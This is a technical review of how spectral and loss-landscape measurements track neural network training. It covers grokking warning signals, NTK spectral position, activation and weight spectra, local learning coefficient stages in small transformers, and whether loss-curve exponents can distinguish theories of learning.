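The best-known claim is that this kind of geometry predicts grokking 600 to 1,700 steps in advance. Xu (2026) states it in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* and credits it to the earlier papers. The range combines two different measurements from those papers, and neither is the spectrum of weight updates. The 1,700-step figure comes from the singular values of the weight matrices themselves, in a single run on addition.

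The 600 steps at the lower end come from a measure of curvature called the commutator defect. To compute it, Xu takes one gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, repeats this in the opposite order, and measures how far apart the weights end up:

D = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|ηg_A| · |ηg_B|)

If the gradients did not change with the weights, the order of the two batches would not matter and D would be zero. For small steps, D is about η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches and H_A and H_B are the Hessians.

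In the 12 arithmetic runs that grokked, D began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before the network reached 90 per cent accuracy on new examples. But D also rose on the two operations that the networks never learned to generalise, by 30- to 50-fold, compared with at least 500-fold in the runs that grokked. Xu points out that this difference is visible only in hindsight, because the two groups overlap while the networks are still memorising. A rise in D therefore means that the loss surface is changing, but it can't be used to predict whether grokking will follow.

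The timing also varies far more than the range suggests. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested two other tasks. Dyck involves working out how deeply brackets are nested, and SCAN involves turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Across learning rates, D rose between 200 and 112,000 steps before grokking, and in one SCAN run the network grokked without any detectable rise. A spectral measure was a worse warning sign. On Dyck, the path of the weights began to spread over more directions before grokking, but on SCAN it was still becoming more concentrated as the network generalised.

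Experiments that changed the training process give mixed evidence about what causes grokking. Limiting movement outside the main directions of training delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. Artificially increasing D had no effect on grokking in arithmetic, but made it happen up to 50 per cent sooner on Dyck. On SCAN, a mild increase helped, but a strong one prevented grokking within the time allowed.

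Xu also tested whether directions from the update spectrum show where the loss is falling. For a network with 315,000 weights, a formula based on slopes and the stability of each direction ranked the directions' contributions fairly well over a window of 30 updates, with a correlation of 0.75. With a window of ten updates, the formula's correlation was only 0.21, while slopes alone reached 0.76. Xu calls this a causal test, but it compares the formula with another estimate, slope times movement, rather than with the result of removing a direction.

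The grokking experiments used networks with at most about 1.5 million weights. Xu also applied the update spectrum to language models with 51 million and 124 million weights, neither of which grokked. In the smaller model, the ratio of the second singular value to the third rose, levelled off and then fell at about step 7,500, close to when the validation loss stopped improving. In the larger model, that ratio hardly followed the loss. The ratio of the third to the fourth followed it with a correlation of 0.87, but Xu chose that ratio after comparing several. The length of the window affected whether the spectrum or the loss appeared to change first. Xu concedes that at this scale the spectrum has no practical advantage over measuring the validation loss.

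## Can spectral progress be measured in large models during training?

Researchers can use a measure called spectral position to estimate how far a transformer's learning has moved into the spectral tail. It requires only gradients, not the NTK. In published tests, spectral position fell further in larger models, but the largest model tested had 134 million weights. Like the loss, spectral position is a single number. The spectra of activations and weight matrices give more detail and can differ between networks with the same loss.

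### Why the NTK is too large

The NTK has one row and one column for every output on every example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so a classifier with one output per class gives a matrix with 500,000 rows and 250 billion entries. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) puts the memory required at about 1.8 terabytes. Its approximation has one entry for each pair of images instead of 100, and needs about 18 gigabytes. For ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes and over a million images, the full matrix would take more than an exabyte (a million terabytes), according to *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws* (2025).

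Language models have many more outputs, because they compute a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a small vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, the NTK for a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens each would have 67 million rows. At four bytes per entry, it would fill 18,000 terabytes.

Software can avoid storing the matrix by computing only its products with chosen vectors, as researchers do with the Hessian. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) describes a package that estimates the largest modes and the sum of the eigenvalues this way. However, the tail consists of far too many small modes to find one at a time.

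### Splitting the slope of the loss

In *Spectral Reach*, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) measure a simpler quantity, the average eigenvalue of the modes that are currently reducing the loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. For half the squared error, g is the residual. For cross-entropy, it is the softmax probabilities minus the correct labels.

By the chain rule, the slope of the loss for one weight is the sum, over all outputs, of gᵢ times the slope of output i for that weight. Squaring these sums and adding them up over all the weights gives

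|∇L|² = Σᵢⱼ gᵢ Θ(i, j) gⱼ = Σₖ λₖ (g·qₖ)²

where Θ is the NTK, and qₖ and λₖ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. A small gradient descent step lowers the loss by about η|∇L|², so each term in the last sum is one mode's contribution to current progress. This split is exact for cross-entropy too. The cross-entropy loss is not a sum over modes, but the square of its slope at any given moment is.

Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them, and each (g·qₖ)² by |g|², separates three factors:

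|∇L|² = |g|² × Σₖ λₖ × Σₖ γₖ² pₖ

The first factor is the loss scale, which shrinks as the predictions improve. The second is the network scale, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. The third is the spectral position, where pₖ is mode k's share of the eigenvalues and γₖ² is the share of g that lies in mode k.

Since the shares γₖ² add up to 1, the spectral position is a weighted average of the normalized eigenvalues pₖ. It is close to 1 if a single mode dominates the NTK and contains nearly all of g, and close to 0 if g lies in the tail. The table gives an example with three modes.

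| Mode | Normalized eigenvalue | Share of g, early | Contribution | Share of g, late | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.560 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| Spectral position | | | 0.595 | | 0.145 |

If the loss scale and network scale were the same at both times, the loss would fall about a quarter as fast late in training.

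### Computing it from gradients

Rearranging the equation gives the spectral position without any eigenvectors:

spectral position = |∇L|² / (|g|² × Σₖ λₖ)

Training already computes ∇L, and g is easy to obtain from the outputs. The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry of the NTK is the squared length of one output's gradient, so we can compute the sum of the NTK's eigenvalues without the entries that link different outputs.

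In the earlier example, the residuals were 0.6 and 0.2 and the NTK had rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then |∇L|² is 1.04, |g|² is 0.40 and the diagonal adds up to 4, so the spectral position is 1.04/(0.40 × 4) = 0.65. The modes have normalized eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and hold 80 and 20 per cent of the residual's energy, and averaging the eigenvalues with those weights also gives 0.65. After one step, the residuals are 0.46 and 0.10, and the spectral position has fallen to 0.60.

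For a language model, computing even the diagonal would require a separate gradient for each of the thousands of outputs per token. Nikolaou and colleagues instead estimate it by multiplying each output by +1 or −1 at random, adding up the results and computing a single gradient of the sum. Suppose two outputs have slopes of 3 and 4 for some weight, so their squares add up to 25. The squared slope of the sum is either (3 + 4)² = 49 or (3 − 4)² = 1, and the average is 25. With ten sets of random signs, the estimate for a single step varies by about 23 per cent, but averaging over 50 steps reduces this to about 3 per cent.

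In practice, the researchers compare the gradient on a training batch with the gradient on a validation batch. The spectral position can then be negative, which means a step on one batch would raise the loss on the other.

Each measurement takes 22 extra forward and backward passes through the network. Nikolaou and colleagues estimate that measuring 801 of 66,116 steps added 27 per cent to the computation in their text experiment, and that measuring 752 of 42,207 steps added 39 per cent in an image experiment. They also had to store a second gradient. Measuring 100 steps in a run of a million would add only 0.2 per cent, so the extra computation need not rule out the method for large models.

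### From a fixed kernel to transformers

Nikolaou and colleagues first checked the calculation on a network whose hidden layer kept its random starting weights, so its NTK was fixed. The inputs had 128 components whose variances fell as k^(−β). The theory predicts that the spectral position at the start of training is proportional to

Σₖ k^(−2β) / (Σₖ k^(−β))²

Raising β from 1 to 3 concentrates the variance in a few components and should increase the spectral position about 13-fold. The measured values, averaged over 100 random repeats, closely matched this prediction. The test covers only the start of training, so it supports the calculation but not any account of what happens later.

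The main experiments used transformers with the architecture of Meta's language model Llama 2. Eight models with 1.2 million to 134 million weights learned to predict the next token in SimpleStories, a collection of two million short stories. Seven models with about 100,000 to 12.5 million weights learned to predict the next pixel in greyscale images from CIFAR-5m.

On both tasks, the spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training, and larger models reached lower values. In small models it levelled off while training continued, whereas in larger ones it kept falling. Nikolaou and colleagues plot the results for each model size as curves but give no table of values. They define a model's spectral reach as how far into the tail it can get, and suggest that larger models achieve lower losses because they can keep learning from weaker modes. On the image task, the spectral position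 also dropped suddenly at times. Nikolaou and colleagues interpret these drops as reorganizations of the network's representation, but did not test this.

Width can affect how strongly a network learns features, which might explain the difference between sizes. To test this, the researchers trained five image classifiers with 460,000 to 7.1 million weights, scaling the starting weights and learning rates to keep feature learning equally strong at every width. Larger models still reached lower spectral positions.

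### Freezing the representation

To test whether learned features help a network reach the tail, Nikolaou and colleagues trained only the last layer and froze the others. The frozen layers came from either a fully trained model or a randomly initialized one. The spectral position was lower with the fully trained model's layers at every model size and on both tasks.

When all the layers could learn, the network scale grew about tenfold during training, which partly offset the fall in spectral position. If the spectral position fell 1,000-fold, for instance, the product of the two would fall only 100-fold. When only the last layer was trained, the network scale stayed constant because the NTK of such a model is fixed.

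The frozen-layer comparison has two weaknesses. Trained features should let the last layer fit the strong modes sooner, so a lower spectral position may only mean that the model with trained features was further along. The last layers also overfitted late in training, which lowers the spectral position too. To reduce the effect of overfitting, the researchers used only the highest 10 per cent of values in each measurement window. They did this for both kinds of model, but it would not remove the bias if one kind overfitted more.

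### What the spectral position leaves out

Larger models had both lower spectral positions and lower losses, and the two measures moved together when Nikolaou and colleagues compared models trained with the same total computation. This does not show that reaching the tail causes lower loss, because the spectral position might follow from the loss instead. Comparing models of different sizes at the same loss would help, but a causal claim requires an experiment that changes the spectral position directly. Nikolaou and colleagues say such interventions are still needed to establish the mechanism.

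Averaging over modes also hides which ones are improving. In the three-mode example, shares of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 give a spectral position of 0.145, as do shares of 0, 0.45 and 0.55. Researchers also need the eigenvectors to tell which tokens or skills a mode involves.

The spectral position can also fall because the NTK changes, even if g has not moved towards weaker modes. If g keeps its early shares of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 while the normalized eigenvalues change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the spectral position falls from 0.595 to 0.38. The eigenvectors can change too, so a mode in the tail at one step may not correspond to any single mode at another.

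Using the starting NTK throughout would avoid this problem but would misrepresent the network. *Empirical Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* reports realistic settings in which networks improve faster with more data than their starting NTKs do.

Nikolaou and colleagues computed part of the NTK directly for a model with 3.8 million weights, using a single story and only 40 of the 4,096 vocabulary entries. After training, g had shifted only moderately towards modes with smaller eigenvalues. They expect a larger shift with more data, but they cannot compute the modes in that case.

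The models were also trained with AdamW, whereas the derivation assumes plain gradient descent. Their spectral position therefore describes the progress that a gradient descent step would make from the current weights. That progress may come from different modes than the progress made by an AdamW step.

### Equal loss, different activations

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute for each token. Their spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue measures how much the activations vary along one principal component. Computing this spectrum requires no gradients and gives one eigenvalue per dimension of the layer, so it is practical for much larger models.

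In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained language models with 12, 36 or 48 layers and up to 3.57 billion weights on web text. They varied the batch size, tuned the learning rate for each one, and compared runs when they reached the same validation loss. Within each model design, runs with different batch sizes had clearly different activation spectra. For one design, they also repeated runs with the same batch size, and these were much more alike than runs with different batch sizes.

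Liu and colleagues summarize the tail of the spectrum by an exponent α, assuming that the j-th eigenvalue is proportional to j^(−α). A smaller α means a flatter tail. The 200th eigenvalue is 57 per cent of the 100th if α is 0.8, and 50 per cent if α is 1. They measured α early in training and counted how many tokens each run eventually needed to reach the target loss. Runs with flatter early tails generally needed fewer tokens. Within a model design, the rank correlation between early α and tokens needed averaged 0.97 for the 12-layer models and 0.95 for the larger ones.

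The evidence from these correlations is limited. The larger designs had at most four batch sizes each, and four runs would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24. Runs of the same design differed mainly in batch size, which could have affected α and the token count separately. The correlations also do not show whether α predicts efficiency better than batch size or early loss does. In the 36-layer models, the correlation was strongest at the deepest layer measured and was weak or inconsistent in sign in early and middle layers.

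A flatter tail is not always a good sign. *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* found that steeper spectra tended to accompany better generalization. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) also report that activation spectra in the feed-forward layers of language models correlate with generalization across model sizes.

Liu and colleagues also measured gradient spectra. They computed a weight matrix's gradient separately on each of 512 texts, stacked the results and took the singular values, as Yongzhong Xu did with successive weight updates. When they gave the input and output layers separate weights, the activation spectrum changed most, and when they limited attention to a sliding window of nearby tokens, the gradient spectrum did. Both modifications let the models reach the target loss with fewer tokens, so token counts alone would not have distinguished them.

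In language models generally, a few directions dominate the gradients. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectra* that about 1.5 per cent of directions dominated throughout training. They associate these directions with recurring patterns of language, and the many weaker directions with information specific to a context. Muon makes equal updates in all directions, which gives the weaker ones more influence.

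### Weights that memorize and weights that generalize

The singular values of the weight matrices themselves, as distinct from those of recent weight updates, can separate networks that have memorized their training data from networks that generalize. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, summarize each matrix by its effective rank, which they define as

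−Σᵢ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

and σᵢ are the singular values. Four equal singular values give 1.39. If one accounts for 97 per cent of the total and the others for 1 per cent each, the result is 0.17. Taking exponentials turns these into effective numbers of directions, 4 and about 1.2.

Yunis and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with either the true labels or random ones. Both reached zero training error, but the inner layers of the networks trained on true labels had a much lower effective rank. In a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, grokking coincided with a fall in effective rank across all the weight matrices. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar fall in image classification.

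Weight decay complicates the grokking result because it lowers the rank by itself. Without weight decay, the transformer neither generalized nor became low-rank during the experiment with 30 per cent of the data, but it did both with 90 per cent. Weight decay is therefore not the only reason generalization and low rank occur together.

The same measure also fell in larger networks for images, speech and text, but gradually and without a sudden switch from memorizing to generalizing. Yunis and colleagues checked whether the large singular values mattered by removing either the top or the bottom half of the singular values from almost every weight matrix. Networks that kept the top half performed nearly as well as the originals.

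In these networks, the singular vectors of neighbouring layers were not aligned at the start and became only weakly aligned during training. Theories of deep linear networks often assume such alignment from the start, so they may not explain why the rank falls.

Low rank is not a reliable test of generalization. Yunis and colleagues note that high-rank solutions might generalize too, and nobody knows in advance the lowest rank a task requires. In Beneventano and colleagues' Shakespeare test, Muon produced higher-rank weights than AdamW and did better.

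## What stages appear when the loss is examined at different levels of precision?

Researchers can divide training into stages by measuring how many weight settings near a network's current ones have almost the same loss. In one small language model, this gave five stages, four of which coincided with recognisable changes in how the model predicted text. The result depends on how much extra loss counts as "almost the same", because some details can be detected only with a tight tolerance.

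### The volume of nearly equivalent weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and the correct output is always 0. The squared error is proportional to a²b², so if a is 0, b can take any value without affecting the loss. Weights that can move in some direction without changing the loss are degenerate. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT) describes how degeneracy affects learning.

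The theory's measure of degeneracy is based on the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the minimum. If the loss near the minimum is w₁² + w₂², these weights fill a circle of radius √ε and area πε, so making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller. If the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, each weight can move up to ε^(1/4) from the minimum, so the area is proportional to √ε and becomes only 10 times smaller.

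As ε approaches zero, the volume is proportional to ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). A lower LLC means more degeneracy.

| Loss near the minimum | LLC |
|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 |
| 100w₁² + w₂² | 1 |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 |

Each separate quadratic direction adds 1/2 to the LLC, each quartic one adds 1/4, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. An ordinary minimum, which is quadratic in all d weights, therefore has an LLC of d/2. The first two rows have the same LLC because steepness changes the eigenvalues of the Hessian but not the exponent.

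But steepness matters at any tolerance above zero. Suppose the loss is w₁² + 0.0001w₂² and both weights lie between −1 and 1. Tightening the tolerance ε from 1 to 0.01 shrinks the area only tenfold, an exponent of 1/2, because w₂ can still take any value in its range. Tightening it from 0.0001 to 0.000001 shrinks the area a hundredfold, an exponent of 1. The shallow direction adds its full 1/2 to the exponent only when the tolerance is below 0.0001.

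### Estimating the LLC by noisy sampling

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The usual method, which Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced, starts from a network's weights w* and takes many small steps around them. Each step combines a move downhill on a random batch of data, a pull back towards w* and a random kick. In the long run, the sampler visits weights w with a probability proportional to

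exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

where n is the number of examples, β is the inverse temperature and γ is the strength of the pull. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

For a single weight with loss w² and no pull, the sampled weights have a variance of 1/(2nβ). Their average loss is also 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2, which is correct. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4. The sampler typically reaches losses about λ̂/(nβ) above the starting point, so a higher temperature (a lower β) means a looser tolerance.

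Deep linear networks have LLCs that can be calculated exactly, so *From Global to Local* (2025) uses them to benchmark samplers. In other networks, the sampler's settings need care. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that if nβ is too small, the sampler can move to a different minimum.

A stronger pull prevents this but lowers the estimate. For a direction with loss μw²/2, the contribution is

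½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ)

which is 1/4 instead of 1/2 when nβμ equals γ. In practice the estimate therefore depends on steepness as well as degeneracy, and its changes during training are easier to interpret than its absolute value. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) estimates the LLC for individual components of a network and sets the pull through an explicit search radius r, with γ = 1/r².

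### The trade-off between loss and degeneracy

In Bayesian learning, the result is not a single set of weights but a probability for every possible set, called the posterior. The posterior probability of a region depends on how well its weights fit the data and on how many such weights there are. With n examples, the fit contributes a factor of about exp(−nL), and the volume of weights within 1/n of the lowest loss contributes about n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm of the product gives the free energy:

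F ≈ nL + λ log n

The posterior assigns the most probability to the region with the lowest free energy. If two solutions have the same loss, it assigns more to the one with the lower LLC. *Patterning* (2026) uses this property to study which of several equally accurate algorithms a network adopts.

Suppose a second solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 5. With 1,000 examples, the lower loss reduces its free energy by 10, but the higher LLC adds 34.5, so the posterior favors the first solution. The two effects cancel when 0.01n = 5 log n, at about n = 4,170. With 10,000 examples, the lower loss subtracts 100 and the higher LLC adds only 46, so the posterior favors the second solution. More data thus makes the posterior jump from a simple solution to a more accurate and complex one.

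Gradient descent is a different process, and nobody has shown in general that it makes the same jumps. Small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) provide some support for the analogy. In these networks, both processes switched rapidly between solutions, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at the switches.

### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two transformers. The first was a language model with 3 million weights and two attention layers, trained on text from the Pile, a large public dataset. They smoothed the LLC curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

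| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use word position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to focus on the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from its context |
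| LM5 | from 17,000 | No change identified |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It relies on the previous-token heads from LM3. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, for example, the model became better at completing later occurrences of the name "Dursley". The two kinds of head had already begun to connect during LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions.

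The second transformer had about 50,000 weights and solved regression problems. Each sequence contained pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model had to infer the rule from earlier pairs. For the first 1,000 steps, it learned to predict zero, the best guess without context. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to infer the rule.

Two more stages followed, ending at steps 126,000 and 320,000. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many weights in its final normalization layer, which rescales activations, shrank to zero. The LLC fell during these stages. Hoogland and colleagues suspect it fell partly because the shrinking weights made the output insensitive to many other weights. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

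The LLC also fell in the language model during LM3. Saddle-to-saddle theories do not explain these declines, because in them each solution is more complex than the last. The free-energy formula allows the declines, since a lower LLC at the same loss lowers F, but it does not explain their timing.

### How reliable are the stages?

Hoogland and colleagues trained each transformer with five random seeds. The first four language-model stages appeared in every run, but in three of the five runs LM5 split into two further stages. All five regression runs had the same five stages. The stage boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count as level.

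For the regression model, the researchers compared the LLC with two summaries of the Hessian: its largest eigenvalues and its trace (the sum of all its eigenvalues). These summaries did not show three of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000 to step 40,000, curvature was already falling while the LLC was still rising. This shows that the LLC measures more than the directions of highest curvature, but the comparison doesn't cover the language model or the Hessian's many small eigenvalues. Two of the regression boundaries were also clearly visible in the ordinary loss, so the LLC was not needed to find them.

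The evidence linking the LLC to the model's abilities is that they change at the same time. Hoogland and colleagues drew the stage boundaries first and then looked for explanations, and they call for experiments that could establish a causal connection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise describes the evidence as largely retrospective, because no one has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

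Later work by Michaelov and colleagues, which didn't use the LLC, found the same progression from single words to longer sequences in many larger models. This makes the order of learning more credible, but it doesn't test the boundaries between stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studied the same five stages by measuring how the sampled weights respond to changes in the data, but still lists the main changes in LM5 as undetermined.

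A change in the LLC can reflect the data as well as the difficulty of the function being learned. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), networks learned to fit polynomials, and the results were consistent with the LLC being lower when the range of inputs was narrower.

### Removing weak patterns from the data

In theory, the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network partway through training is not at one. The estimates still look sensible, and Chen and Murfet (2025) suggest a partial explanation in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. The weights may be at a minimum for the patterns the network has learned so far.

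These patterns come from a singular value decomposition of the matrix of probabilities that one piece of text follows another. Each pattern, or mode, pairs a group of contexts with their likely continuations. One mode in the Pile links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" with "to". In the simplest case, where token y always follows token x and appears nowhere else, the singular value is the square root of x's frequency. It is 0.1 if x makes up 1 per cent of the text, and 0.01 if x makes up 0.01 per cent.

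Chen and Murfet then remove the modes beyond a cut-off and take the closest valid probability distribution that the remaining modes can form. They prove that LLC estimates for the original and simplified data are close if switching between the two datasets barely changes the loss and its gradient wherever the sampler goes. In that case, the estimate describes the strong patterns in the data and contains almost no information about the weak ones.

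The inverse temperature β sets the resolution. At a higher β, the same small difference in loss has a larger effect on the estimate, so the simplified data must include more modes, covering rarer patterns, to give the same result.

This result is mathematical and was not tested by an experiment comparing estimates on original and simplified text. One of its demanding conditions is that γ must be greater than nβM, where M is an upper limit on the curvature. With settings that Chen and Murfet used for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights (nβ = 10 and γ = 300), M must be below 30. They cite a measurement of 150 for a small image network and found no measurement for large transformers. When the condition holds, the pull towards w* is stronger than the curvature in every direction. By the formula above, each quadratic direction then contributes less than 1/4 to the estimate instead of 1/2.

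### Ranking circuits by efficiency

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Dmitry’s Koan* that an explanation of a network is meaningful only at a stated level of precision. For example, counts of short word sequences account for most of the gap in loss between an untrained language model and a state-of-the-art one, but a program that used only those counts would predict text less well than GPT-1. Vaintrob therefore suggests repeating each experiment on versions of the network that have been degraded to a chosen, higher loss.

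Sampling at a higher temperature is one way to degrade a network. Vaintrob pictures the network as a collection of circuits, each of which does one job, and defines a circuit's efficiency as the improvement it brings divided by its complexity. As the temperature rises, the least efficient circuits should disappear first. Measuring the network at many temperatures would give a spectrum of its circuits, ordered by efficiency.

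In a simplified version, a circuit survives if nβ times its reduction in loss is greater than its complexity. Suppose that memorizing one example has a complexity of 1 and lowers the average loss by 0.0001, while a general rule has a complexity of 50 and lowers it by 0.05. The memorized example survives only if nβ is above 10,000 and the rule only if nβ is above 1,000, so at nβ = 3,000 only the rule is left.

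Vaintrob makes different predictions for different tasks:

- If a network has only memorized its examples, all its circuits have similar efficiency and should disappear at about the same temperature.
- In modular addition, memorized examples should disappear before the general rule. Vaintrob reports that experiments with Nina Panickssery matched this prediction closely.
- If the target is a sum of products of ±1 inputs, products of many inputs should disappear before products of few, because they take more information to specify.

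Circuits do not simply disappear in the reverse of the order in which training builds them. In modular addition, the memorized examples are both learned first and lost first, because they are simple but inefficient. Training also depends on what the network has already learned, as the leap conjecture implies, but a circuit's efficiency does not.

Vaintrob calls these pictures cartoons, since real circuits depend on one another and develop gradually. They share this weakness with the quantization model.

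### Do exact singularities matter at realistic precision?

A singularity is a point where the set of best weights is not smooth. In the network with loss a²b², the best weights form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the singularity. The theoretical LLC describes such points in the limit of zero tolerance. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob argues that this limit is usually irrelevant, because real training never comes close to the necessary precision.

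The main example is a network with one input, 128 tanh units and 256 weights that learns to output zero. Its squared error splits exactly into Hermite modes, and the energies of the higher modes fall extremely fast. With n examples, modes with an energy far below 1/n have almost no effect. The number of modes that matter grows roughly as the square of log n, and Vaintrob expects the LLC estimate to grow the same way. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles log n, which would roughly quadruple the estimate. The results of a sampling experiment matched this prediction.

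Vaintrob calculates that the estimate would settle at its theoretical value only with an astronomically large dataset. With less data, it would measure how many modes are visible at the current precision, not the shape of the singularity. This does not justify returning to the Hessian, which is zero in every direction at the singularity in this example.

Ben Gerraty, a doctoral student who works on SLT, replied that the theoretical LLC in the example was much lower than Vaintrob had stated. Vaintrob accepted the correction but said the main problem remained. The correction does reduce how far the estimate falls below the theoretical value.

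Gerraty also objected that the argument only works if the LLC grows with the network's width, which is not true of every network. A two-layer linear network with one input and one output multiplies its input by s = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … . When it learns to output zero, its loss is proportional to s² and its LLC is 1/2, however many hidden units it has. The amount of data needed to reach the limit might then not depend on width either. Gerraty pointed out that the LLC of some ReLU networks is also independent of width. Vaintrob agreed that linear networks have a much lower LLC, so the claim about astronomical datasets depends on the type of network.

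Another commenter suggested that Chen and Murfet had already dealt with the problem. Vaintrob disagreed because Chen and Murfet simplify the data but still use the geometry of the loss to describe the result, and the objection is about that geometry at a finite tolerance.

Neither side rejects the LLC estimates. Hoogland and colleagues' stages could be real changes in a network's effective complexity even if exact singularities had nothing to do with them. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that Vaintrob co-wrote, proposes matching the resolution of an analysis to the finest detail that a network has learned, but does not yet provide a method for finding that level.

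Estimating the LLC of the same network at many temperatures could test the two views. The estimate should stay constant over a wide range of nβ if a singularity determines it, but keep rising with nβ if it reflects the number of visible modes. The test would have to allow for the pull towards w*, which lowers the estimate less as nβ grows and so would also make the estimate rise.

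## Which measurements can tell the theories of learning apart?

The slope of a loss curve cannot distinguish the main theories of learning, because fixed-kernel learning and discrete skills can produce the same power law. A better test divides the time a component takes to rise by the time it takes to get half-way. This ratio is about ten times larger for a fixed kernel than for a network that learns in steps from very small weights. More than one theory may apply to the same network, since the neural tangent kernel (NTK) often changes quickly early in training and slowly afterwards.

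### Different theories, same exponent

If the eigenvalues of a fixed kernel and the energies of the target both fall as k^(−(1+α)), the earlier formula for fixed-kernel learning, t^(−(a−1)/b), gives a loss that falls as t^(−α/(1+α)). The quantization model gives the same law for training steps if all skills are equally difficult, their frequencies are proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and their learning times are inversely proportional to their frequencies.

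To see why the two agree, let pₖ = k^(−(1+α)) stand for the eigenvalue in one theory and the frequency in the other. Let S(u) be the share of a component's loss that remains when pₖt = u. For a fixed kernel with a learning rate of 1, S(u) is exp(−2u). For a sudden skill, S is 1 until u reaches a threshold and 0 afterwards. Either way,

L(t) = Σₖ pₖ S(pₖt) ≈ ∫ k^(−(1+α)) S(k^(−(1+α)) t) dk = C t^(−α/(1+α))

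where the last step substitutes u for k^(−(1+α)) t. The shape of S affects the constant C but not the exponent. With α = 1 and a threshold of 0.393, even the constants match. The loss from sudden skills is then 0.064 at t = 100 and 0.032 at t = 400, within 0.001 of the fixed-kernel values given earlier.

Other dynamics give power laws too. In *A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics*, Zhang (2025) derives an exponent of (a − 1)n/(bm) for any process in which a slow mode's progress grows as λᵐtⁿ. An exponent of 1/2 could therefore come from a fixed kernel with a = b = 2, or from feature learning on a harder target with a = 5/3 and b = 2.

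Comparing several exponents does not always tell the theories apart. With a = b = 1 + α, both theories also predict that the loss falls as N^(−α) when model size N is the limiting factor. When the number of examples is the limiting factor, the kernel theory predicts an exponent of α and the quantization model predicts α/(1+α). But Minniti and colleagues show that the quantization model's exponent becomes α/(1+α+δ) if skill k needs a number of relevant examples proportional to k^δ. If δ is −α, so that rarer skills need fewer relevant examples each, both theories predict an exponent of α.

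Exponents can still rule out particular versions of a theory. According to *Physics of Skill Learning*, the quantization and Domino models both give a model-size exponent of zero when skill frequency is proportional to 1/k, which clearly disagrees with observations.

### Unmixing a single curve

Recovering the separate components from the loss curve is an ill-posed problem, meaning that a tiny change in the curve can completely change the answer. This is true even if the curve is an exact sum of exponential decays, and so determines their rates and sizes.

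Suppose one loss is the sum of two modes that start out equal and decay at rates of 0.7 and 1.3. A second loss has three modes that decay at rates of 0.48, 1 and 1.52, with two thirds of the initial loss in the middle one and a sixth in each of the others. If both losses start at 1, they never differ by more than 0.004, so a little measurement noise would hide whether there were two modes or three.

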